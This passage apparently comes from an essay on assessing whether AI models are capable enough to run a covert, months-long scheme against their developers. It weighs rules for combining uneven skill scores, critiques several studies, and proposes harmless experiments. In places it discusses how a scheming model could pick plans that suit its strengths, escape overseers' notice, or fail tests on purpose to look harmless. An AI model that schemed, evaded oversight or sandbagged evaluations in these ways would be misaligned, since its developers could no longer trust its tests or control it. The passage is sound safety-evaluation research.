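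When a strength is superhuman, the main question is whether the rule has a floor. A system that scores 10 for planning reaches the threshold under the geometric mean once its recall hits 250, but never reaches it under the harmonic mean. The choice between exponents of −1 (the harmonic mean) and −2 only matters much for systems whose planning falls between 25 and about 50, because below 25 a system misses the threshold under both rules however good its recall. If there is a floor and the system is below it, further gains in recall can't change the verdict, so the assessor can stop tracking them. If there is no floor, a low planning score only raises the recall the system needs, and the next model might have that much.

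There may be a floor in some cases, because using a strength often takes a little of the weak skill. A system that can recall ten thousand plans still has to choose one that suits its situation, and choosing well is part of planning. But some weaknesses can be bypassed. A shopkeeper with a calculator can run the shop whether they are slightly bad at multiplication or hopeless at it. Whether there is a floor probably depends on the function.

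Ordinary cases can't show which rule is right, because the rules give them nearly the same score. A system with recall of 80 and planning of 60 scores 70 by the arithmetic mean, 69.3 by the geometric mean and 68.6 by the harmonic mean, and most tests couldn't detect a difference that small. Fourati supports stricter rules partly by citing evidence that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, but abilities can be correlated even if one can substitute for another. The correlation also means that few people have the extreme mix of strength and weakness on which the rules diverge, so human data has the same limitation as ordinary cases. To find out whether there is a floor, researchers have to look at tasks where a system is extremely strong in one relevant skill and very weak in another.

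They also need tests that can measure an enormous strength, which a test capped at 100 can't do. The five-skill system scored 43 under the harmonic mean. If recall, speed and breadth were each really 180 on an open-ended scale, the harmonic mean would be exactly 50, with planning and coherence still at 30 and 20. With unlimited strengths it would approach 60. The harmonic mean implies a floor of only 10 for each of the two weak skills, and both are above it. So even an assessor who is right to use the harmonic mean could wrongly clear this system because the tests cap scores at 100.

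Stating the floors directly would be more transparent. For example, an assessor could claim that a months-long campaign needs coherence of at least 25, and that above this level the skills can be averaged. Others could then test this by looking for a system with coherence of 15 that completes comparable work. The harmonic mean also sets a floor, but the formula and the number of skills determine it, and few readers would notice it.

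### What GPT-5's zero does to its score

Fourati applied power means to the ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-4 and for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

| Model | Arithmetic (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric (p = 0) | p = −0.5 | Harmonic (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so its geometric mean should be zero rather than 16, because a product that includes a zero is zero. Fourati avoids this by raising any score below a millionth to a millionth, a value he suggests readers can view as a minimal detectable competence.

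The result depends heavily on this choice. The ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues now publish for GPT-5 average 57, and raising working memory from 40 to 50 reproduces Fourati's 58. With those scores, the geometric mean is 16 if the constant is a millionth of full marks. Fourati's formula as written has scores out of 100 and a constant of a millionth of a point, and that gives 10. Larger constants change the result much more:

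| Value used in place of zero, out of 100 | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 58 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 58 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 58 | 25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 58.1 | 39 | 9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 46 | 27 |

An evaluator with a limited number of memory tasks couldn't distinguish an ability of 0.0001% from one of 1%, but that difference changes the geometric mean from 16 to 39. If the threshold were 30, whether GPT-5 had reached it would depend on a number that Fourati introduced to keep the mean from falling to zero. His broader point about averages still holds, but the 16 shouldn't be read as a measurement of how capable GPT-5 is.

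Fourati also tried a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 with a memory storage score of 30 and all other scores unchanged. Its arithmetic mean is 61, only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55 and its harmonic mean from zero to about 50. Fourati concludes that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can bring disproportionate gains. An inability argument that relies on a strict rule can therefore fail after one product update that gives the model a usable memory, even though the average hardly changes.

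The result also depends on how finely the skills are divided. GPT-5's score of 70 for on-the-spot reasoning is a weighted average of five parts. It got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's mental states, half marks for induction, and zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. Fourati calculated that a weighted geometric mean of these parts is 19. An assessor who keeps subdividing will probably find a zero somewhere in any system, and under a strict rule, that zero decides the result. The boundaries between skills therefore need as much justification as the exponent.

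Fourati recognises that the strict rules are too harsh and the lenient ones too generous, so he proposes averaging the score over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. He supports this by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard collection of reasoning tasks. This evidence is thin because it covers only two models and compares each with a different benchmark. There is also no particular reason why a percentage on a puzzle set should match a percentage of general intelligence.

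In a safety assessment, averaging the results of different rules is a poor way to handle doubt about which rule is right. Suppose an assessor thinks the arithmetic mean and the minimum are equally likely to be correct for the five-skill system. The mean gives 66 and the minimum gives 20. These average 43, which is below the threshold of 50, but the assessor believes there is a 50% chance that the system is well over the threshold. The assessor should report that chance instead of the average.

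### Hard tests and weak skills

Strict rules can also make a hard test look like a weak skill. Fourati also applied his method to results on 17 benchmarks, including GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1's plain average is 58, but its harmonic mean is about 11. Two very low scores cause most of the gap: 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of very difficult contest problems, and 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests understanding of what is on a computer screen. Leaving out MathArena Apex raises the harmonic mean to about 28, and leaving out both raises it to about 52. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on another mathematics competition in the same list, so its 1% on MathArena Apex reflects the difficulty of the questions more than a weakness in mathematics.

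Taking the minimum depends even more on scores being comparable across skills, because it uses only one of them. An assessor who calls planning a system's weakest skill must assume that 30 for planning is worse than 90 for recall in a sense that matters to the task. Prunty and colleagues wrote detailed rubrics for grading how demanding each question is, and even they don't assume that a level of 4 in one skill equals a level of 4 in another.

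The scores and the rule must also refer to the same skills. Reynolds points out that two well-supported inferences may not form a supported chain, because the conclusion of the first may differ from the premise of the second. For example, one evaluator might measure "planning" with logic puzzles, while someone else fits a combining rule to data on "planning" in software projects. The rule doesn't apply to the puzzle scores unless someone shows that they predict planning in software projects.

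### Whether jagged systems are safer than smooth ones

One way to get a common scale is to compare every score with human performance. Morris and colleagues take the system's score on a task, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The result is how many standard deviations the system is above or below the human average. They limit this number to a fixed range, such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme result doesn't outweigh the others. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these limited scores across all tasks. It is zero if the system's limited score is the same on every task.

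Morris and colleagues illustrate the index with two tasks, which are far too few to describe a model and are meant only to explain the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 and 0.47 above average, for an index of 0.91. In this example, the newer model was smoother and also better at both tasks.

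Limiting the scores is a drawback in a safety assessment. Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary. A system 3 standard deviations faster than people gets the same score as one 300 standard deviations faster. If enough speed could make up for poor planning, the assessor would need to know about that difference, and the index discards it.

Morris and colleagues suggest that jagged systems are less likely to escape human control than smooth ones, because complex plans across several domains require broad competence. But a system with superhuman skill in a narrow area and little common sense could raise the risk of accidents and misuse, so they don't claim that jagged systems are safer in general.

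Whether the claim about loss of control is right depends on which smooth system the jagged one is compared with. The smooth system could match the jagged one's best skill, its average skill or its worst skill. The table compares the five-skill system with all three.

| System | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagged: 95, 95, 90, 30, 20 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 20 |
| Smooth, same best skill: 95 throughout | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
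| Smooth, same average: 66 throughout | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Smooth, same worst skill: 20 throughout | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the best skill stays fixed, the claim is true but nearly trivial, because the smooth system is at least as good at everything and therefore more capable of scheming. If the worst skill stays fixed, the jagged system is at least as good at everything, and its extra strengths can only help it scheme. The claim is then wrong except under the minimum, where the two systems tie.

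The claim is most interesting when the two systems have the same arithmetic mean. The smooth system then scores higher under the stricter rules, but with an exponent of 2 the jagged system leads by 74 to 66. So the claim holds only if weak skills count for more than they do in a plain average. Because that is part of the dispute between the weakest-link and compensatory readings, the claim isn't independent evidence for the weakest-link reading.

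The relevant comparison depends on what the developer is about to do. Training a model to plan better while leaving its best skills alone makes it smoother and probably more dangerous. Giving the same model stronger coding skills makes it more jagged, but that can't make it less capable of scheming either. Both changes add ability, even though they move the jaggedness index in opposite directions. The change in jaggedness matters by itself only if improving one skill weakens another.

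Morris and colleagues use "floor" to mean the lowest level among a system's general abilities, not the level a task requires. They leave open whether models with a floor at the level they call "Competent" could, if much stronger in certain areas, bring risks that people had expected only from more advanced systems.

The five-skill example shows why that could happen. If planning and coherence rise to 55 and the other skills stay the same, the system scores 78 by the arithmetic mean, about 75 by the geometric mean, 73 by the harmonic mean and 55 by the minimum. It therefore reaches the threshold of 50 under all four rules, even though it is still quite jagged, with a gap of 40 points between its best and worst skills. Under every rule except the minimum, its strengths also put it well ahead of a smooth system that scores 55 in every skill.

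## Testing on data whether strengths offset weaknesses

A combining rule predicts which tasks an uneven system will complete, so test results can support or undermine it. The obvious approach is to give many systems many tasks, record which tasks each one completes, and see which rule best explains the results. Psychologists have been developing tools for this since the 1950s, because examiners face a similar question about pupils.

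### From right and wrong answers to abilities

Item response theory is a statistical method for estimating ability from answers to test questions. A plain percentage treats all questions alike, so a pupil who gets 60% in an easy exam looks as able as one who gets 60% in a hard one. Item response theory instead estimates the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In its simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is:

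P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the pupil's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ turns any number into a probability. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. That chance rises to 73% when ability is one point above the difficulty, 88% at two points and 95% at three, and it falls to 27% at one point below. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

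The analyst starts with only a table of right and wrong answers, and a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make this table most probable. Adding one point to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. A planning ability of −1 can be interpreted only after someone specifies which tasks have a difficulty of 0.

### Adding skills or multiplying chances

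Most tasks draw on several skills, and analysts have extended the formula in two main ways. The compensatory form adds the skills together before converting the total into a probability:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − b)

The non-compensatory form works out a separate chance for each skill and multiplies them:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) illustrates the non-compensatory form with the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. A pupil has to understand both fractions and equations to solve it, and even great skill with one doesn't make up for not understanding the other.

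Suppose a system has a recall of 3 and a planning ability of −1, and all difficulties are 0. Its chance of success is σ(2), or 0.88, under the compensatory form and 0.95 × 0.27, or 0.26, under the non-compensatory form. The table compares this system with three others.

| Recall | Planning | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
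| 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

Under the non-compensatory form, two more points of recall barely raise the uneven system's chance of success, and no amount of recall can raise it above 27%, the system's chance of getting the planning right. One more point of planning nearly doubles the system's chance of success. A system therefore needs a planning ability of at least 0 to succeed at least half the time, however good its recall.

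But a task may require only a little planning. If the planning difficulty were −4 instead of 0, the uneven system would succeed 91% of the time even under the non-compensatory form. So an assessor who has shown that two skills combine multiplicatively still has to find out how much of the weak skill the scheme requires.

Neither form describes cases where either skill is enough by itself, such as the shopkeeper with a calculator. If recall and planning were separate routes to success with independent chances, the uneven system would succeed 97% of the time. Reducing its planning to −5 would only lower this to 95%, whereas under the compensatory form it would fall to 12%. Data that count against the compensatory form therefore don't rule out this kind of substitution.

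### Two planning abilities in language models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, applied both forms to language models. They used ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about formally defined planning problems, such as moving parcels between cities by plane. The questions are of eight kinds, with 130 of each. Three kinds ask what is possible now, what an action would change, and which step of a plan fails first. Three more ask for facts that can never become true, actions that can never become possible, and a landmark, which is something that must become true in every successful plan. The last two ask for a good next action and for the unnecessary steps in a plan.

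The researchers tested open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. The models answered directly, reasoned step by step before answering, or worked as agents that recorded their search in files. Each combination of a model and a way of working counted as one respondent, and the comparison of statistical forms used 27 respondents from nine models.

| Abilities | Form | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy | AIC | BIC |
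|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.3571 | 84.7% | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| 2 | Compensatory | 0.3528 | 84.7% | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| 2 | Non-compensatory | 0.3249 | 86.1% | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| 3 | Compensatory | 0.3518 | 84.6% | 25,071 | 25,715 |
| 3 | Non-compensatory | 0.3208 | 86.2% | 22,824 | 23,468 |
| 4 | Compensatory | 0.3522 | 84.6% | 27,171 | 28,030 |
| 4 | Non-compensatory | 0.3194 | 86.3% | 24,773 | 25,632 |

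Held-out loss measures how badly a form predicts answers that the researchers left out when fitting it. AIC and BIC measure fit to the data with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower values are better for all three. The non-compensatory form with two abilities has the lowest AIC and BIC, and Huang and colleagues prefer it. Forms with three or four abilities predict held-out answers slightly better, but they need many more parameters.

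The researchers call one of the two abilities operational reasoning, or judging which actions are possible now and what they change. The other is structural enumeration, or working out what can and can't happen across all the situations that might arise. Operational reasoning scores rose by 4.34 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size, while structural enumeration scores rose by only 0.07. Reasoning step by step also improved operational reasoning but not structural enumeration.

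A larger model is much stronger in one ability but still fails the questions that need the other. This looks like good evidence for the weakest-link reading, but the comparison has a problem.

### What the better fit shows

The compensatory form in this study gives every ability the same weight on every question, so only the total matters. It can't distinguish a respondent with abilities of 3 and −1 from one with 1 and 1. Mathematically, it is the single-ability form with redundant parameters, so it was bound to predict about as well as that form and to do worse on AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. In effect, the study compares one ability with several abilities multiplied together.

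A fairer rival would let the weights differ between questions:

P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

This is the usual compensatory form, which Tamano and colleagues use. It could explain why larger models still fail structural questions by giving operational reasoning a weight near zero on those questions. The two kinds of question would then test different abilities, and the data would provide little evidence about what happens when one question needs both. The results suggest that planning is more than one ability, but they don't settle whether the abilities combine by multiplication.

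The statistical margin is also thinner than it looks in the table. Converted into probabilities, the held-out losses show that the single-ability form gave the correct outcome about a 70% chance on average, and the preferred form about 72%. The BIC result depends on which sample size is used, because BIC penalises parameters more heavily in larger samples. The gap between the published AIC and BIC values implies a sample size of nine, which is the number of models. With the 27 respondents as the sample, BIC is about 22,700 for the single-ability form and 23,800 for the preferred form, so it favours the single-ability form. The held-out results don't depend on this choice, and they are the best evidence for the preferred form.

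Both abilities the study measured are kinds of planning, which is a more basic limitation for the dispute about scheming. The study didn't measure recall, so it can't show whether recall makes up for poor planning. It also left out the strongest proprietary models, which might behave differently.

It does show that an assessor shouldn't treat "planning" as one number. The form of the question also matters. Models succeeded about 3% of the time when they had to name an action that can never become possible, and 63% when they only had to answer yes or no. Much of that difference is luck, since guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question, but an assessor who had only the second figure would judge the models' planning very differently.

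A low score may also understate what a model has worked out internally. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average across the tasks, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. On questions about what an action changes, the classifier was right and the model wrong in 45% of cases. The models' internal activity evidently contained some of the information needed for a better answer, though a classifier trained on correct answers can use that information in ways the model may not be able to.

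### Supplying the missing ability from outside

Huang and colleagues also ran an intervention, which is better evidence about substitution than the fit statistics. For questions about which facts can become true, they gave Qwen3.5-27B a list of the possibilities computed by a conventional planning program. Its accuracy rose from 55% without a list to 70% with a complete one. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the list's content mattered. A subtly falsified list lowered accuracy by about 23 points.

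When the model wrote its own program to list the possibilities, its accuracy was only 35%, mostly because the program misrepresented the problem. An agent that used the same model but kept its search in files scored 54% across all eight kinds of question, below the 62% the model scored by reasoning step by step.

So an outside tool performed a function that the model's own skills and notes could not. This supports the distinction between functions and skills, but the benefit was narrow. The complete list hardly changed accuracy on landmarks (54% before, 52% after) and raised it only from 7% to 10% on actions that can never become possible. Accuracy with a partial list was 37%, worse than with no list. An assessor can't assume that any tool aimed at a weakness will fix it.

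### A combining rule chosen on simulated systems

Prunty and colleagues measured both recall and planning in six AI systems. Two language models rated every question from 0 to 5 on how much it demanded each of 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the ratings disagreed and merged the rest into eight dimensions, leaving 19,535 usable questions. They then estimated each system's level of each ability from the questions it got right. The table shows averages over the six systems.

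| Dimension | Accuracy on questions that need it | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for facts | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social understanding | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Combining and controlling information | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Memory for events | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Reasoning about how actions bring about results | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Knowing that unseen objects persist | 45.8% | 0.29 |

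The accuracies for factual memory and planning differ by less than two percentage points, yet the estimated levels differ by 3.6, a factor of about 37 on the underlying scale. Nearly every question needs both abilities, so the two accuracies are calculated from almost the same questions and can't be used to distinguish the abilities. The levels are estimated from how success changes as a question demands more of each ability, which requires a combining rule. The size of the gap between the levels therefore depends partly on the rule.

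The rule was the soft minimum with a temperature of 1. It would give the system with abilities of 3 and −1 a chance of 0.42, between the multiplied and the summed results. To choose the temperature, Prunty and colleagues simulated answers from 20 artificial agents with known abilities and checked how closely the method's estimates correlated with those abilities.

| Temperature | Average correlation | Correlation for the worst dimension |
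|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully compensatory) | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

At each temperature, the researchers used the same rule to create the answers and to analyse them. The results show that abilities are easier to tell apart if weak skills are bottlenecks, but not whether weak skills actually are bottlenecks. A temperature of 1 is therefore an assumption about the six systems. Anyone relying on the gap between recall and planning would need to estimate the profiles again at several other temperatures and check that the gap remains.

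The researchers dropped two abilities that also matter for scheming: attention and inhibitory control, and prospective memory (remembering to do something later). The two raters' scores for prospective memory were essentially uncorrelated. A covert campaign lasting months would seem to need both abilities, but the published profiles don't include them.

### What goes wrong when the rule is wrong

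Using the wrong rule for combining skills can distort the estimates without looking wrong overall. Tamano and colleagues simulated a million learners with two uncorrelated skills answering 120 problems, 100 of which required both skills. They multiplied the chances of success on each skill, so the data were non-compensatory by construction. They then analysed the answers as though the skills added together.

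The estimates were roughly right for most learners, but not for those with uneven skills. For learners in the top quarter on one skill and the bottom quarter on the other, the analysis underestimated the stronger skill by about 0.4 standard deviations and got the weaker skill about right. It slightly overestimated learners who were near the average on both skills.

The system with a recall of 3 and planning of −1 shows why this happens. The compensatory form predicts that it will solve 88% of problems that require both skills, but it solves only 26%. The simplest way to account for the extra failures is to lower the estimate of its recall.

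The opposite mistake, analysing results as though skills multiply when they actually offset each other, matters more to somebody assessing scheming. Tamano and colleagues expect this analysis to overestimate the weaker skill, though they didn't test this. A model that gets through planning tasks by recalling plans would then appear to be a decent planner. The assessor might not clear it, which is the cautious outcome, but would be wrong about why it succeeds and might expect it to fail at planning tasks where recall still works.

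Good overall fit does little to rule out either mistake. *Dynamical Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (Tamano and Mochihashi, 2026) describes earlier simulations in which both forms gave very similar estimates and the differences vanished as the skills became more correlated. Only about an eighth of learners fall in those extreme groups even if the two skills are independent, so errors about them barely affect the average. Non-compensatory forms also need more data and give less precise estimates, which is one reason analysts often default to the compensatory form.

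AI systems pose the opposite problem. In the study by Prunty and colleagues, all six systems had similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses. If nearly all systems share such a pattern, researchers will find few strong planners with poor recall, or weak planners with ordinary recall, to compare with the rest. Collecting more scores from similar systems won't fix this, so researchers have to change one ability at a time.

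### Taking a support away

One way to test whether a strength offsets a weakness is to remove whatever seems to be making up for the weakness. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) regards general intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, which is a set of abilities that tend to occur together, plus the mechanisms that hold them together when something goes wrong. For example, a person whose working memory suffers under stress may rely more on what they already know.

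On this view, a single round of testing can't distinguish a durable ability from a workaround, so testers have to disturb the system. A model may seem to remember a user's preferences only because they are still in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, and lose them when that text is removed. Another model may retrieve facts well while it has access to a database, then make facts up when it doesn't.

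This suggests a removal test, in which evaluators weaken the supporting tool or memory and see whether performance drops somewhat or collapses. Suppose a model completes 70% of long projects when it can keep notes. If it still completes 60% without them, something else lets it finish most of those projects. If it completes only 5%, nothing else in the system can do what the notes did.

Reynolds wants to know whether the ability really belongs to the model. This hardly matters to a safety assessor, because external memory can sustain a scheme just as well as the model's own. The assessor needs to know whether that support will be available in deployment. If the model's performance collapses without notes, that supports the inability argument only if the deployed model has no way to store information, such as writing files.

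Removing one support at a time can miss a backup. If a model can use either its notes or its message history to carry on, removing one may do little damage, but removing both might end the project. In fault-tree terms, the two supports together form a cut set, though neither does alone.

Testers should also try several levels of removal. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the model did worse with half a list than with no list, so a tester who compared only the half list with the full one would have overestimated how much the model needed the list.

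Reynolds proposes summarising such tests by correlating a system's scores before and after the disturbance. The correlation shows whether the profile keeps its shape but ignores the overall level, so a system whose scores all fell by half would get a perfect mark for stability. Anyone assessing scheming should look at the size of the drop.

### An experiment with deliveries

A harmless experiment could vary recall and planning separately. Suppose a model has to schedule deliveries in an invented town, which it can't have read about in training, and a program checks whether each schedule works.

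The researchers vary recall by giving the model access to 0, 50 or 5,000 solved schedules. They vary planning difficulty by changing how many deliveries depend on earlier ones, while keeping the number of deliveries and the length of the instructions the same. Making planning harder stands in for making the model worse at planning, because in item response theory only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the result.

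The experiment tests for an interaction, meaning that the benefit of recall depends on the level of planning. The table shows what the two forms predict when each skill is either 1 point below the difficulty or 3 points above it.

| Recall | Planning | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 12% | 7% |
| Strong | Weak | 88% | 26% |
| Weak | Strong | 88% | 26% |
| Strong | Strong | 99.8% | 91% |

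Under the compensatory form, strong recall helps more when planning is weak, adding 76 percentage points compared with 12 when planning is strong. The reverse is true under the non-compensatory form, where strong recall adds 18 points when planning is weak and 65 when it is strong.

The researchers should analyse the logarithm of the odds instead of raw percentages, since success rates near 100% have little room to rise. On that scale, recall adds exactly 4 points in both rows under the compensatory form, so recall and planning do not interact. Under the non-compensatory form, recall adds about 1.5 points when planning is weak and 3.3 when planning is strong.

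With 200 deliveries for each of the nine combinations, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the predictions in the table, though the real differences may well be smaller than predicted. Separate tests should confirm that the solved schedules improve recall and that the extra dependencies make only the planning harder. The design should also include irrelevant text of the same length and misleading examples as controls, as Huang and colleagues did.

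The hardest planning problems would be the most informative. If success on them keeps rising as the collection grows from 50 solved schedules to 5,000, planning has no obvious floor within the range tested. If success levels off at a low rate, planning may have a floor, or the larger collection may contain nothing relevant. To tell which, the researchers should include some schedules that closely match the new deliveries and see whether the model uses them.

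### From deliveries to scheming

Even a clear result about deliveries might not apply to a covert campaign. Item response theory assumes that a task's difficulty is fixed and that, given a system's abilities, success on one task doesn't affect success on the next. Neither assumption holds in a covert campaign, because one suspicious act may make the overseers look harder at everything that follows.

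Strengths also have more opportunity to compensate for weaknesses in ordinary work than in scheming, because a model that recalls an unsuitable schedule can discard it and try another without getting caught. Recall is probably less useful for scheming, since models have read about many ordinary projects and presumably far fewer successful covert campaigns by an AI against its developer. Notes that keep an ordinary project on course could also expose a scheming model.

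These differences all make the weakest-link reading more plausible for scheming than ordinary results would suggest, but others favour compensation. A test sets the task, whereas a schemer can choose a plan that relies on its strengths and avoids whatever it does badly. Findings about normal tasks should also apply fairly well to playing along, which is hardly different from ordinary work. The data may be misleading too, because item response theory treats every wrong answer as a lack of ability, and a model that wanted to look harmless could fail on purpose.

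Researchers could make the delivery experiment more like real scheming, while keeping it harmless, by adding an inspector who cancels all remaining deliveries after the first visible mistake and by letting the model choose which deliveries to attempt. If strong recall makes up for weak planning in the original version but not with the inspector, it did so only because the model was free to make mistakes, and the original result is little evidence of how the model would do in a months-long covert campaign. If strong recall still makes up for weak planning with the inspector, especially when the model picks deliveries that suit it, a low planning score is much weaker evidence that the model can't scheme.

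## Whether recall and breadth can replace planning

A model that plans badly might recall a plan someone else devised, keep so many options open that it never needs one good plan, or get a person or another program to plan for it.

### Remembering a plan

Most people who organise a wedding copy an earlier one and change the date, the guests and the menu. A model that has read about many projects could do the same, and its plan wouldn't have to be original to work. But recall only retrieves the earlier plan. The model must first recognise that its situation resembles a recorded one, and after retrieving the plan it must change whatever doesn't fit.

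Researchers can see how much a model depends on recognition by disguising familiar problems. Blocksworld is a decades-old puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced more and more of the words that describe the blocks' arrangement, without changing the puzzles or their shortest solutions. A language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual words to 40.0% with all of them replaced. It never refused to answer, but it more often wrote actions that were garbled or weren't possible at that point.

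The damage is partly reversible. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes asking OpenAI's o4-mini to translate disguised problems back into ordinary terms. Its success rate rose from 60% to 98% on one task and from 40% to 64% on Blocksworld. The model could evidently solve many of these problems once they were in familiar terms, so a model that scores low on a disguised test may score higher if somebody restates the problem.

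Tests that disguise planning problems with meaningless words may also be unfairly hard. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025), GPT-4o wrote programs to solve whole families of planning problems. It struggled when the names were meaningless. With new names that still made sense, its programs did as well as with the original names in every family but one. This result is the best reason to think that recall helps beyond the exact cases a model has read about, since a real office is full of meaningful names.

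Real offices also have local peculiarities. Suppose a model is organising an office move from a standard checklist, but the building allows deliveries only on Sundays. Working out which steps this affects is planning. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) reports that adding constraints to familiar problems more than halved the performance of DeepSeek models that had been doing well. Wholly new kinds of problem are harder still. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes planners trained on ten kinds of problem and tested on two others. Their plans mostly obeyed the rules but often went in circles or wandered without reaching the goal. Ten kinds may be too few to learn planning in general, a limitation stated in the paper.

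Researchers can use chess to vary how familiar a position is to a model without knowing what the model has read. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third of the positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, a third came from ten random moves by each side, and a third had pieces placed at random. They scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. The models ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed.

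| | Familiar positions | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |

The illegal moves are more informative than the average losses, because the rules are the same in every position. Claude's figures overstate the problem, since nearly half of its illegal moves were answers in invalid notation, but this hardly affects Gemini's. The average losses are harder to interpret because they also varied for Lc0, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself. Lc0 never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from about 4 to 54 across the three kinds of position. This is probably because unfamiliar positions are harder for any player, or because mistakes in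 them lead to larger losses.

Reasoning helped GPT-5 a great deal. With moderate reasoning, its average loss was 12 in familiar positions and 299 in scattered ones, though a loss of 299 is still about as bad as giving away a bishop every move. Pleiss and colleagues stress that the second figure is 25 times the first, up from 16 times with minimal reasoning, and they suggest that reasoning mostly amplifies what the model has memorised. But their percentages imply that the gap between the two losses shrank from about 795 to 287. The gap should matter more to an assessor than the ratio, because whether a plan survives depends on how bad its mistakes are, not on how they compare with mistakes made elsewhere.

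The best evidence that models do more than remember comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions over 1,000 steps long, and checked every plan with a program. They then replaced all the names in the problems with random strings, which does not affect Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three conventional planning programs they ran.

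| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often saw through the disguise on four kinds of problem, for example by recognising a warehouse puzzle called Sokoban from its structure, but never on the other four. With the disguise, it lost seven of the 104 problems it had solved in the recognised group and seven of the 141 in the other. If it were relying on recall, the disguise should have hurt much more on the kinds it didn't recognise. However, a model may notice a resemblance without writing it down.

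Recall was still useful. On Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and building the stacks from there, which makes a hard search easy but the plan longer. A weak planner with good recall would benefit in the same way, provided it can tell when a known method applies.

These results also mean that "weak planning" is becoming an outdated description of the best models, at least for puzzles that state every fact and in which actions always have the expected effect. In a covert campaign, some facts are unstated and actions can have unexpected effects. To test whether recall is enough under those conditions, evaluators could use harmless projects in which the standard plan fails because of one local fact that the model can discover. A model that notices the fact and repairs the plan already has most of the planning ability it needs, but more recall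 won't help a model that keeps following the standard plan.

Records of past schemes are probably a worse guide to planning than records of weddings, because the best-documented frauds and spy rings tend to be the ones that somebody uncovered. A model that copied them would copy plans that worked for a while and then failed, though it would often have read why they failed.

### Many plans instead of one

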